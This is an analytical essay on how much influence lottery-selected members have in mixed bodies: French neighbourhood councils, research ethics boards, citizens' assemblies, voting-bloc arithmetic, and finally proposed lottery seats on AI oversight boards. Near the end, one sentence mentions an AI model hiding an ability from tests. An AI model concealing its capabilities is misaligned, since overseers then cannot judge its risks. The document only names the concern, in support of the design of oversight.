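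By January 2023, 55 per cent of the councils were active and 17 per cent met occasionally, while 26 per cent had disappeared or barely existed, according to Chapet and colleagues. State funding fell from 5.2 million euros in 2016 to under a million in 2022, though the earlier figure probably included the cost of training new councils. Casillo and Rousseaux still defend the lottery. They found that it worked very well in the few places where it attracted and kept people who would not otherwise have come, and that it had a marked effect on those people.

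### Who spoke for the council

Neither review includes a count of who spoke, so the evidence on who dominated discussions comes from members' accounts. At the workshop, members complained that experts often monopolised the discussion, and that professionals and association members used technical language. A resident told Casillo and Rousseaux that the association members were the ones who knew things, while residents counted for nothing.

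Town halls had often invited associations by name because the associations knew the neighbourhood and could handle paperwork. Some associations then used the council to promote their own causes. Others saw the council as a way for residents to gain a real say and helped them do so. Chapet and colleagues add that some associations received money under the city contract that the council was supposed to help evaluate, which led some residents to doubt their impartiality. Residents who were used to meetings kept many councils going, but their fluency could intimidate less experienced residents and drive them away.

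The larger imbalance was in the committees that ran the city contract. In the 2018 survey, staff reported that 87 per cent of councils had seats on steering committees. Of these, 38 per cent only received information, 48 per cent gave an opinion and 15 per cent helped to make the decisions. Members reported less involvement. Of the 42 councils that Casillo and Rousseaux interviewed, 20 did not know that such committees existed or had no invitation to them, and about a quarter attended only to listen. Six reported a real discussion, and three of those could vote on some grants. The samples differ, but even by the staff's account, most delegates had no part in the decisions.

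In some towns, officials and politicians met beforehand without the residents, so the formal session only confirmed what they had agreed. "We are invited to look, not to speak," one interviewee said.

### How far town halls steered

Politicians and municipal staff took part in the councils' work even though they were kept off the councils. Town hall staff reported in a survey that municipal employees helped to call meetings, set agendas, allocate speaking time or write minutes in more than a third of the councils. Employees took part in decisions in 15 per cent, and elected politicians did so in 7 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because the respondents worked for the town halls that were breaking the rules.

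Town halls gained further leverage because the councils depended on them for practical support. Of the 42 councils, 32 had a budget, but only seven managed it themselves. Of the 27 that could use a meeting room, 18 had no key. One council had nowhere to keep a printer and had to ask the town's communications department to print leaflets for an event the council had organised itself. The department refused unless the leaflets carried the town's logo. These arrangements do not dictate members' opinions, but a council that wants to criticise the town hall may need its permission to book a room.

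Casillo and Rousseaux describe four ways in which town halls behaved:

- Some hired an outside facilitator, occasionally one the council had helped to choose, and withdrew as soon as they could.
- Others meant to help but ended up running the meetings, because they could not imagine a productive one without a fixed agenda and a single chair.
- Others left the council without replies or resources, having decided that they already consulted residents well enough.
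- Others attended everything, decided what the council should do and sent the minutes to the mayor.

In some places an elected politician looked after the council personally, and this close relationship made members feel independent. If members had been asked in a questionnaire whether they felt free to speak, their answers would have looked like a success.

The interviews may make the councils' position look worse than it was. Some town halls withheld contacts or tried to choose whom the researchers met, so the researchers found some members through activist networks and social centres. This probably brought in more councils that were at odds with their town hall. However, some town halls also telephoned after the interviews to correct remarks they assumed members had made, which supports the members' complaint.

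Councils gained some formal independence. Chapet and colleagues report that the share legally attached to a local authority fell from 30 per cent at the end of 2016 to 19 per cent two years later, while the share that had formed their own association rose from 15 to 26 per cent. An association can receive money directly, but it also needs statutes, officers and accounts, and some members lost interest when a few people took charge.

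Leaving the councils alone would not have solved the problem either, since nearly everyone interviewed wanted regular contact with officials, on whom the councils depended for documents and dates. Training posed a similar difficulty. Most councils received some, but more than half of the 42 had received training they had not chosen, and a trainer who explains what a council is for also influences what it will do. Officials expected members to learn how urban policy works and still speak as ordinary residents. One consultant thought the officials, rather than the members, needed to unlearn something.

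### One or two lay members among experts

Research ethics boards, which decide whether a study on human subjects may go ahead, have included lay people for much longer than French neighbourhood councils have. In the United States, they must include a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. One person can fill both roles, as *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* notes, so a board of experts can meet the requirement with a single outsider. Institutions appoint these members instead of drawing them by lot.

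In the same article, 28 non-scientists on the 14 boards of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, said they contributed actively to decisions and felt that others listened. In studies at academic health centres, by contrast, non-scientists and outside members felt ill prepared and not respected. The agency's boards averaged two non-scientists each, which may have helped, but the studies also differed in setting and method.

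Most of the 28 saw checking the consent forms as their main responsibility. This suits a non-scientist, who can tell whether a patient would understand the form. It could also confine them, because a member may be listened to on wording every month without ever affecting whether a risky trial goes ahead. The law gives little guidance, and *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* found no clear account of what lay members are supposed to contribute. Professionals do not always want them either. In a survey at a Riyadh hospital, *Awareness of Medical Professionals Regarding Research Ethics in a Tertiary Care Hospital*, only 48 per cent supported having a non-medical member from outside the institution.

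A single lay member who objects to a study also has no lay ally. Suppose that 30 per cent of the public would object to some feature of a study and that the scientists on the board would not. One person drawn at random has a 30 per cent chance of sharing the objection. With two lay members, the chance that both share it is 9 per cent. With five, the chance that at least two do is 47 per cent, and with twelve it is 91 per cent. An objector without an ally has to decide whether everyone else has missed something or whether they themselves have misunderstood the science, and the second will often seem more likely. A chair can make this easier by inviting the lay member to speak first, but the lay member will still have no ally.

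### Insiders and long terms

Some lay members already share the institution's outlook when they join, so it is hard to separate drift towards that outlook from the effect of recruitment. The scoping review found that boards recruit lay members unsystematically, and that some of these members have close ties to the university or are retired doctors or scientists. *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020) describes one such case. After a research career of more than fifty years, including 25 on ethics boards as a representative of scientists, Butcher joined the board of the Ochsner medical centre in Louisiana as a community member. He had once worked at Ochsner, and he offered his services after a conversation with his own doctor, who chaired the board.

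Butcher argues that a scientific background is an advantage, and he is probably right that he can spot dangers that other community members would miss. But a board already has scientists who can do that. The scoping review cites a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. A retired researcher is less likely to bring that disagreement to the board.

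*Members of the Same Club*, based on 46 interviews at 34 American institutions, reports that ethics board members may want to help the researchers whose proposals they judge, or may be competing with them. Lay members start with fewer such interests than scientists, but they can develop loyalties to their colleagues on the board. Of 72 ethics committee members interviewed in India for *Perceptions about controlled human infection model (CHIM) studies*, which asked about research that deliberately infects volunteers, 28 had served for more than ten years, including two of the nine lay members and 26 of the other 63. The interviewers found the members respectful, at ease with one another and willing to reconsider their first positions. That could be a sign of good deliberation, or members may have learned over the years which objections their colleagues take seriously. Interviews at one point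 in time cannot show which explanation is right.

### From appointment to lottery

Evidence from appointed lay members only partly applies to members drawn by lot. Lay members' isolation depends on how many seats they hold, so a lottery would not fix it. If people chosen for a medical board felt ill prepared, people drawn from the whole population would probably feel even less prepared without training. However, a lottery would make it much less likely that the public's seat goes to a retired scientist who is also the chair's patient. Evidence from appointed members may therefore understate how independent lottery members could be.

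The French councils show that this advantage is easy to lose. If few people accept and the organisers have to find replacements, the institution is again choosing the members. Long terms may also affect the two kinds of member differently. Ethics board members may stay until they think like the institution, whereas many French residents left long before that could happen. Fixed terms, with new members joining in pairs or larger groups, would address both this drift towards the institution's views and members' isolation, but would require repeated training.

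A board could measure deference by asking every member to score a study's risk out of ten, privately, before and after the discussion. Lay members may have good reasons to move towards the scientists, so the board would need to compare them with scientists who start out equally alone. If outnumbered scientists usually move by one point and outnumbered lay members by three, the ordinary discomfort of being in a minority does not explain the whole shift among lay members, and their lay status is contributing to it, though part of the difference may still come from what they had to learn.

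## What decides whether lottery members have influence

Mixed bodies differ in many ways at once, so comparing any two of them cannot isolate a single cause of influence. The table covers nine bodies in which citizens and officials worked together, and the assemblies of Ostbelgien, where they meet only afterwards.

| Body | Citizens' share of seats | Who set the agenda | Who decided, and how | Length | Talk and opinion | Outcome |
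|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's Constitutional Convention | 67% | Government; members added two topics | Joint secret ballot, simple majority | 14 months | Politicians spoke somewhat more than their share; opinion moved both ways | Politicians may have tipped the vote on the voting age |
| Southampton assembly | 79% | Organisers | Joint vote | Two weekends | A third reported domination, later fewer | Top priority was missing from council leaders' plan |
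| Korsholm hearings | About 75%, all volunteers | Municipality | No vote | Two hours | Politicians spoke more than their share | Not measured |
| Turku panel | 89% (80% in mixed groups) | City | Council decides later | One online event | Councillors made no measurable difference to opinion | Not measured |
| Brussels committees | 75% | Parliament, sometimes after a petition | Citizens advise, MPs decide | Four days and two evenings (biodiversity) | Observers saw MPs with disproportionate influence | MPs can reject any proposal |
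| Ostbelgien assemblies | 100% | Citizens' council; parliament now supplies some topics | Citizens alone; parliament replies | Several weekends | Citizens relied on secretary and moderator | Parliament accepted 8 of 44 early proposals unchanged |
| Conference on the Future of Europe, plenary | 18–24% | EU institutions | Consensus of four groups of officials | Six weekends | No published count | Most proposals survived, some in weaker form |
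| Japan's mixed courts | 67% | Prosecutors | Five of nine votes, including a judge and a citizen | One trial | Most lay judges found it easy to speak | Sentences changed in both directions |
| French trial scheme, 2012–2013 | 40% | Prosecutors | Three of five votes | Sixteen months | Not measured | No major change |
| French neighbourhood councils | At least 50% by law, often less | Council, often steered by town hall | Advice only | Years | Members complained about experts and associations | Few delegates helped to make decisions |

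Citizens held a clear majority of the seats in seven of these ten cases. The only evidence about lottery members in a minority comes from the Conference plenary, the French trial scheme and some of the French neighbourhood councils, and no one has published a count of who spoke in any of them. A large share of seats also did not guarantee influence. In Brussels, citizens hold three quarters of the seats and can still lose every decision.

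### Blocs and voting rules

Officials can control a vote without controlling the discussion if enough of them vote the same way. Suppose *n* people vote, *m* votes are enough to win, and *b* of the voters form a bloc. The bloc needs *m* − *b* votes from the other *n* − *b* voters. In a 99-member body that decides by simple majority, *m* is 50, so a bloc of 33 politicians needs only 17 of the 66 citizens to vote with it. To defeat the bloc, at least 50 citizens, or 76 per cent, must vote against it.

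If each citizen voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, the bloc would win more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It would usually win even if most citizens disagreed with it:

| Chance that each citizen agrees with the bloc | Chance that the bloc wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 20% | 15% |

These figures assume that citizens decide independently, but they hear the same speakers and one another, which makes lopsided results more likely. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05 among all 66, the bloc's chance of winning when each citizen is equally likely to vote either way falls to about 98 per cent.

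Ireland's politicians had the seats for such a bloc but did not vote as one. Farrell and colleagues point out that the secret ballot in effect prevented the parties from imposing a whip. The politicians who answered the surveys before each debate were unanimous on three of the seven topics and divided on the other four, though only 6 to 17 answered on each. A divided group of officials still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than a bloc has. On the voting age, 12 of 17 favoured change. If all 33 politicians had split in that proportion, about 23 would have been in favour, and the change would have needed the votes of 27 citizens, instead of the 17 needed if all the politicians had backed it.

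Voting rules can matter as much as the number of citizens. The main mixed courts in Japan, Taiwan and France all seat three judges with six citizens. Three judges who want to convict need the votes of two citizens in Japan, three in Taiwan and four in France. If the citizens voted independently at even odds, the judges would secure a conviction in 89 per cent of cases in Japan, 66 per cent in Taiwan and 34 per cent in France. In the French pilot scheme, with two citizens, they would secure one every time.

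The Conference plenary's rule required the agreement of four groups of officials but not of the citizens. If a simple majority of the 449 members (225 votes) had been enough, the 108 citizens, voting together, would have needed 117 of the other 341 members, or about a third. With allies in the European Parliament, they could have won some votes. But a majority rule would not have made the citizens a bloc, because they had no whip, no common programme and little time to work one out.

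### A model parliament with seats filled by lot

In *Accidental Politicians*, Pluchino, Garofalo and colleagues (2011) at the University of Catania used a computer model to show how independent members might improve a parliament that party blocs control. They simulated a parliament of 500 members with two parties and a varying number of independents drawn by lot. They gave each member two scores between −1 and 1, one for how much the member's proposals benefit the member and one for how much they benefit society.

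Members then propose laws and vote on them. An independent supports a law only if it is at least as good for society as the independent's own proposals and offers them enough personal benefit. The model draws this benefit at random for each independent and each party. Party members support everything their own party proposes and judge other proposals by a single party standard. A law needs 251 votes to pass. The parliament's "efficiency" is the percentage of proposals that pass, multiplied by the average social benefit of those that do.

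With no independents and a 60–40 split between the parties, about 70 per cent of proposals passed, but their average social benefit was close to zero because the larger party passed its bad ideas along with its good ones. With only independents, the average benefit was 0.89 but about 2 per cent of proposals passed. Efficiency was low in both cases, at 0.57 and 1.78 on a scale from −100 to 100. Between these two extremes it rose to a peak of 12 to 18, according to *Citizen assemblies* (Sotgiu, Pluchino and Rapisarda, 2025).

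The best number of independents follows from the same arithmetic as the bloc vote. Let *N* be the number of seats and *p* the larger party's share of the seats that are not filled by lot. For a proposal of average social benefit, half the independents have lower social scores than the proposal, and half of those see enough personal benefit in it, so a quarter vote for it. The peak comes where the larger party and a quarter of the independents together just reach a majority:

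(*N* − *N\**)*p* + *N\**/4 = *N*/2 + 1

Solving for the number of independents gives

*N\** = (2*N* − 4*Np* + 4) / (1 − 4*p*)

With 500 seats and a 60–40 split between the parties, *N\**, the formula's best number of independents, is 140. The larger party then has 216 seats and needs 35 independents for a majority. Leaving aside the smaller party's votes, a proposal that is better than average for society attracts more than 35 independents and passes, while a worse one fails. The formula gives 15 independents for a 51–49 split and 271 for an 80–20 split, close to the peaks of 20 and 280 in the simulations. Members drawn by lot can therefore do the most good as a minority, at least when the parties are fairly evenly matched.

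That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that members drawn by lot stay independent. Pluchino and colleagues recommend barring them from the next parliament, so that parties have less chance to capture them, but nobody in the simulation talks to anyone else. If 35 of the 140 independents, a quarter of them, followed the larger party, it would have 251 votes for anything it proposed, and bad proposals would pass again.

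Real members might well defer to parties or professional politicians. Escobar and Elstub (2026), in *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*, a report for Carnegie UK, warn that citizens in a lottery-based second chamber would face such a wide range of issues that they might rely on cues from the parties. According to Belgian research cited by Farrell and colleagues, a mixed chamber was popular with the public, but professional politicians might dominate it intellectually.

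Some of the model's other assumptions also favour lottery members. Everyone can see exactly how much a law would benefit society, which is the main thing people in real parliaments disagree about. The parties' positions are random, so a governing party's programme brings society no benefit on average. The gain from independents shrinks when parties tolerate more dissent, as they do in some free votes. Pluchino and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out governments, second chambers and additional parties. In *Why lot?* (2021), Caserta, Pluchino and colleagues restate the main result, that adding independents helps up to a critical point, but do not test it on a real parliament.

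The 2025 version moves the citizens out of parliament and into an assembly of 150 people drawn by lot. The assembly votes on its members' ideas until one wins a majority, then sends that idea to a two-party parliament. Once about 40 per cent of proposals came from the assembly, this arrangement was more efficient than the best mixed parliament. The comparison is biased towards the assembly, which weakens the case for the Ostbelgien model over the Brussels one. The assembly rejects most ideas before parliament sees them, so those rejections do not lower the percentage of proposals that pass, whereas every proposal rejected in the mixed parliament reduces its efficiency.

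### Status, tokens and persistent minorities

Research on small groups suggests why people may have more or less influence than their votes would give them. According to expectation states theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed from the 1950s on, people who share a task quickly form expectations about who will be good at it. They rely on cues such as occupation and sex, then give the people they rate highly more chances to speak and more credit for what they say.

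In Korsholm, politicians talked more than their share, as the theory predicts from their occupation. Men did not talk more than their share, although sex is also one of the cues the theory relies on. *When citizens met politicians* cites earlier research that women in a minority are most likely to be heard in groups that largely agree, and most participants in Korsholm opposed the merger. In Ireland, members reported the most domination in discussions of the electoral system and parliamentary reform. If rank alone had mattered, politicians would have seemed just as dominant on blasphemy. The Irish pattern fits the theory, which gives extra weight to status that is relevant to the task, but it also fits the simpler explanation that politicians know more about elections than about blasphemy.

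The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied women in a mostly male American company in the 1970s, thought proportions mattered most. She called members of a minority tokens if they made up less than about 15 per cent of a group. Tokens attracted extra attention, and colleagues treated them as representatives of their minority and expected them to keep to a narrow role. The non-scientists on American ethics boards, who see checking consent forms as their main job, closely fit this description, though institutions appoint them instead of drawing them by lot.

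A group's share of the seats explains less in other cases. Korsholm's politicians were also outnumbered, so being in a minority does not silence people who have status. The two citizens on a French trial court held 40 per cent of the seats, far above Kanter's threshold, but the judges could still convict without them.

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici showed that a small minority can change minds if it is consistent. In his best-known experiment, from 1969, groups of six people judged the colour of blue slides, and two of the six were secretly working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the others answered green about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when the two called only some slides green. Lottery members are badly placed to act as a consistent minority, because they start as strangers and often disagree. The Conference delegates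 came from four panels and had to defend texts that many of them had not helped to write.

Politicians find it easier to be consistent, and the Irish weekend surveys give some support to the idea that this helps them. On the three topics where every politician who answered favoured change, 12 of the 25 members who opposed it on Saturday had changed their minds by Sunday, compared with 10 of 48 on the four topics where politicians were divided. Same-sex marriage and blasphemy are the most comparable topics, because about three quarters of citizens supported change on both at the start. Seven of the 11 opponents changed their minds on marriage, where politicians were united, compared with one of nine on blasphemy, where they were divided.

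These numbers are small and come from percentages that Farrell and colleagues published, and the speakers were different each weekend. On the clause about women in the home, all four opponents changed their minds even though the politicians were not unanimous. Grönlund and colleagues found no effect on citizens' opinions in Turku, where nearly every mixed group had councillors from two parties. Seating officials who disagree with one another may be one of the easiest ways to protect lottery members.

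The theory also predicts that determined lottery members can win over officials, and in Swedish courts a single lay judge can sometimes sway colleagues. But Swedish lay judges are party nominees who often hold settled views and work repeatedly with the same colleagues, and a person drawn by lot for one trial has neither advantage.

### Time, ground rules and facilitation

More time together probably helps citizens take part on equal terms with politicians, as the Irish and English cases suggest, although Turku's single event also went well. One Irish citizen who had opposed including politicians came to find them helpful, and others described them as useful sounding boards. The politicians' standing may matter too, as American citizens were also very satisfied after online discussions with members of Congress, though satisfied citizens may still have deferred to them.

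Long contact also has a drawback. Farrell and colleagues recommend shorter processes because the Irish members may have got into the habit of agreeing to change. This recommendation is in tension with their view that time protected citizens from domination. A process could perhaps meet both concerns by giving citizens plenty of time on a single topic and then replacing them.

*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) offers the widest evidence on design, comparing 22 mini-publics with 427 participants. Participants rated a list of considerations and ranked the policy options before and after deliberating. The study's index of group reasoning is high when pairs of people agree or disagree about the options to a similar degree as they do about the considerations. Reasoning improved by 0.89 standard deviations on average. It clearly improved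 in 14 groups and clearly worsened in one.

They then looked for combinations of conditions that went with strong or weak improvement. Their summary associates voting, "strategic stakeholder involvement" and high impact on decisions with weaker reasoning, which makes them sound like three separate causes. The detailed results are narrower. Reasoning failed to improve in two combinations:

- stakeholders, meaning people with a direct interest in the issue, deliberating with a high impact on the decision;
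- a vote at the end of a short process with low impact and no activities to build the group first.

High impact on the decision was associated with better reasoning when the participants were ordinary citizens and the issue was simple, as with a decision about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Ordinary citizens also reasoned better when they had a long process, group-building activities, no vote and little impact on the decision. Voting may therefore do little harm in a process with enough time, but the study can't show whether this is true because none of its 22 cases combined a vote with group-building.

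Only two of the groups consisted of stakeholders. One brought together members of support groups for genetic conditions, and the other was mostly people from government agencies and landowners with an interest in forests in New Mexico. Ordinary citizens discussed the same issues in separate groups, so the study can't show how citizens reason when people with a stake sit beside them. The index could also miss capture, because a group whose members all adopted the same official's reasons and preferences would look perfectly consistent.

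Still, the results give organisers a reason to spend time on group-building before members discuss the subject. Veri and Niemeyer think these activities let members work out their own norms for discussion. In a mixed body, that could make it easier for a citizen to interrupt a senator.

Lottery members' influence also depends on who writes the ground rules. The Irish government's resolution did not specify how the Convention should work. The Convention's members agreed at their first meeting to vote by secret ballot, and the chair kept reminding them of principles such as "equality of voice". Farrell and colleagues contrast this with Australia's constitutional convention of 1998, where politicians sat with ordinary citizens who had not been chosen by lot. It adopted the usual parliamentary procedures, which the politicians already knew how to use.

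Facilitators enforce such rules, but Korsholm's transcripts show that they cannot remove every advantage. Even when citizens get a turn to speak, councillors know more about the budget.

### What officials stand to lose, and who joins

The clearest link between officials' interests and their behaviour is the Irish politicians' reluctance to change the electoral system, though this finding was statistically uncertain. Farrell and colleagues point out that the citizens, though chosen by lottery, had interests too. The two reforms on which citizens were more reluctant than the politicians, a lower voting age and votes for emigrants, would have diluted the votes of existing voters.

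The two English assemblies show how hard it is to tell from a vote whether officials' interests shaped it. According to Public Sector Executive, the citizen-only assembly in Sheffield voted for a Yorkshire-wide body with powers to raise taxes and make laws, while the mixed assembly in Southampton voted for a directly elected body for Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. Councillors may have steered the Southampton assembly away from more ambitious powers, but Yorkshire also has a stronger regional identity, so its citizens might have asked for more anyway.

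Officials with a strong interest are also the most likely to join, as in Ireland and Turku. Choosing officials by lot, as Farrell and colleagues propose, would prevent this only if those chosen attended. If a parliament were evenly divided on a question, a random draw of 33 members would put 23 or more on a given side less than one time in fifty. Letting members send substitutes would remove that protection.

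### Staff, experts and uptake

People without a vote have some of the strongest influence, and no seat share or voting rule protects lottery members from it. Academic staff drafted the Irish ballots, a moderator's summaries in Ostbelgien left out citizens' points, and French town halls kept the keys to meeting rooms.

One safeguard is to have people from outside the institution run the meetings. In Brussels, MPs asked an outside firm's facilitators to rule out any recommendation about the Josaphat site, and the firm refused. Escobar and Elstub see advantages in permanent staff, because hiring outside organisations costs more and the institution learns less from each process. The Scottish Parliament has a staff team that designs and facilitates its citizens' panels, and uses an outside firm only to recruit members. But politicians can pressure employees more easily, and can abolish their jobs.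 The president of Germany's Bundestag recently dissolved its unit for organising citizens' assemblies. A parliament could keep its own staff for logistics and hire facilitators separately, at some extra expense.

Experts may sway lottery members less than critics fear. In March 2021, 70 Finns discussed pandemic restrictions in an online mini-public. Half of them questioned a lawyer and a sociologist on the first day and health experts on the second, and the other half did so in the reverse order. Those who heard the health experts first came to favour binding orders over recommendations more strongly, but this shift reversed after they heard the lawyer and the sociologist. By the end, neither the experts' fields nor their order had a consistent effect on opinions.

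The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. Citizens also had a good deal of control, because they wrote the questions in small groups and discussed the answers afterwards without the experts. An expert who sits at the table all weekend, or is the only one invited, might have more influence. In a mixed body, the officials are often both experts and members, so citizens rarely get time to discuss an answer without the person who gave it.

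After the last meeting, influence depends on whether anyone acts on the recommendations. The Bundestag held a citizens' assembly on nutrition in 2023–24, and Escobar and Elstub report that the responsible committee ran out of time to consider the assembly's recommendations before the early election of February 2025. They suggest requiring a public response, which can make it harder to drop a recommendation quietly. The requirement cannot guarantee action, because a weak promise or a reasoned refusal, of which there have been many in Ostbelgien, also counts as a response.

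Whether members expect parliament to act on their proposals also affects what they do while they are still meeting. Citizens who expect to be ignored may leave, as many did from French neighbourhood councils. Those who think parliament is listening may propose only what they expect it to accept.

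## Lottery members on AI oversight boards

An AI oversight board is a small standing body that reviews or decides on an AI developer's policies, releases or safety measures. On such a board, the pressure on lottery members to ask only for what others will accept could come from the developer, which may have set up the board and may also pay for it.

Five existing bodies show who gets such seats today. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each have one, and the EU has two that help enforce its AI Act. The fifth, Meta's Oversight Board, has reviewed the company's decisions since 2020, though it deals with posts on Facebook and Instagram rather than AI models.

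| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four trustees and a vacancy | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | Oversees safety and security practices |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 experts | European Commission | Advises regulators and alerts them to risks |
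| EU Advisory Forum | 174 people from universities, industry and civil society | European Commission | Advises regulators |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Experts, including human rights lawyers | Meta and the board together, as of 2022 | Reviews cases and recommends policy changes |

### Who has the seats now

Anthropic set up its Trust to fill a gap in company law. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that its legal form, the public benefit corporation, allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. The trustees hold no shares in the company and are chosen for their expertise (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of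 the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the public has no more say over the trustees than over the directors.

The Trust's power also has a limit. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve one of the Trust's four directors and put the choice to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic's president sits on that committee. The company's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes for the other three directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

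OpenAI's committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* listed four members in 2024: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, who chairs it; the head of the website Quora; a retired general; and a former general counsel of Sony. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has joined them. Kolter and Christiano can only observe the company's own board, but OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the other three as members of both boards. If nobody has left, three of the committee's five members help to direct the company they oversee.

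The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Scientific Panel has at least one expert from each member state and at most three from any country, and aims for a balance of men and women, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Civic lotteries use similar quotas, but the Commission chose the panel's members itself. The Advisory Forum has 174 members from academia, industry and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

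Harris (2022), a Meta vice-president, wrote in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* that Meta and the board chose the new members together. All five bodies thus appoint their members, and none of the selection procedures they describe includes a lottery.

### A nine-seat board with three lottery members

Suppose an oversight board has nine members, three of them chosen by lottery, and needs five votes to pass a proposal. If the other six members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, there are 64 equally likely combinations of their votes. Three lottery members who vote together decide the result when two, three or four of the six vote yes. With fewer yes votes the proposal fails whatever the lottery members do, and with more it passes without them. They therefore decide the result in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 cases, or 78 per cent.

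If all six official members vote together, the lottery members decide no cases. They lose most of their influence even when the official members are only partly united. If four of the six always vote together and the other two vote independently, the lottery members decide 25 per cent of cases. Official members may vote together without conspiring, because people with similar careers who have read the same briefing may reach the same conclusion.

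One remedy is to give lottery members five of the nine seats. They could then win any vote by voting together, but they will often disagree, and four united officials would need only one of their votes. Another remedy keeps three lottery seats but requires every decision to have an overall majority and the votes of at least two lottery members. The table shows how often united officials would get a proposal passed under each rule, assuming that the lottery members decide independently.

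| Chance that each lottery member agrees with the officials | Three seats, simple majority | Five seats, simple majority | Three seats, two of whom must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 97% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 83% | 22% |
| 20% | 100% | 67% | 10% |

The two-of-three rule protects the lottery members' view much better than two extra seats do when the officials are united. It mainly lets them block proposals, since they still need two officials' votes to pass their own.

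The effect of a refusal depends on whether the board votes to approve releases or to stop them. If the board must approve each release, two lottery members can block one. If models are released unless the board votes to stop them, the same two members can prevent the other seven from stopping a dangerous model. A board that adopts the rule for approvals should therefore let a simple majority order a halt. It also needs trained substitutes, because when one lottery member is ill, the rule requires both of the others to agree.

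### Terms, staff and information

Members who want another term have a reason to please whoever grants it. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and vote on future trustees, according to LessWrong writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Members of Meta's Oversight Board can serve up to three three-year terms, according to the board's notice about its leadership. Long service builds knowledge, but it may also lead members to adopt their colleagues' assumptions, as on research ethics boards.

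A single two-year term would remove the incentive to seek reappointment. With only three lottery seats, however, replacing one person at a time makes each newcomer the least experienced member, and replacing all three at once loses what they have learned. The board could draw the next three members six months early and let them attend without a vote.

Lottery members also need staff who do not report to the company. A board briefed only by the developer would depend on it as much as many French neighbourhood councils depended on their town halls. Meta's board is partly protected from this. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back, and the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* describes a separate company that the trust owns. The latest payment was 13 million dollars, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. But the money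 only covers the board's work through 2028, as its co-chair Carozza writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, and members know that Meta will then decide whether to pay more. A small budget of their own for an independent technical adviser may matter more to lottery members than the size of the whole fund.

The adviser would be of little use without access to the company's papers. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter has "full observation rights" at meetings of OpenAI's company board and access to the information it receives about AI safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). Lottery members should get the same papers as everyone else, at the same time. If they get a summary instead, the person who writes it decides what they can object to. In Ostbelgien, the moderator's summaries left out citizens' points in a similar way.

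They should also meet alone before each joint session, as citizens came to do in Brussels. The three could spend a day with their adviser, write down their questions and privately score the risk of a release before any executive speaks. This would help them act together, which strangers find hard, and the scores would later show how far the discussion had moved them. But they might arrive with their minds made up.

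### Conflicts of interest and reasons for refusals

Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Trust in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of the job affected any of the Trust's decisions, but a rule barring trustees from working for the company for some years after leaving would have kept the question from arising. Such a rule would matter at least as much for lottery members, since a job at an AI company might be worth far more to them than to a former judge.

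The EU's Scientific Panel bars anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one, and its members' declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he handles the conflict of interest by taking no part in OpenAI matters or in any evaluation of models.

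Most people drawn by lot would have fewer ties to the industry than these experts. But Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so members of the public can now own shares in the company, sometimes through a pension fund without knowing it. A sensible rule might require lottery members to sell shares they hold directly but exempt those held by their pension fund.

When the developer refuses one of the board's recommendations, it should publish its reasons, as Ostbelgien's parliament must. Meta has promised to respond publicly to the Oversight Board's recommendations, and had answered 326 by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). MediaPost reports that Meta carried out about three quarters of the recommendations made since 2020. As in Ostbelgien, that share is hard to interpret without knowing what Meta would have done anyway. An AI board could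 make its record more informative by publishing the lottery members' votes separately, as Brussels does.

### Objections

The most common worry is that lottery members would not understand the technology. Existing boards include people who aren't AI specialists, such as a general and a former central banker. They rely on experts for the facts and judge for themselves which risks are acceptable, and lottery members could do the same. But a former central banker has decades of practice reading long briefings and questioning the people who wrote them, so lottery members would need paid time to train. Some questions also leave little room for lay judgement, such as whether a test would catch a model that hides an ability. A lottery seat would make little sense on the EU's Scientific Panel, which exists to answer such questions. It would fit better on a board that decides how much risk is acceptable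 in a release.

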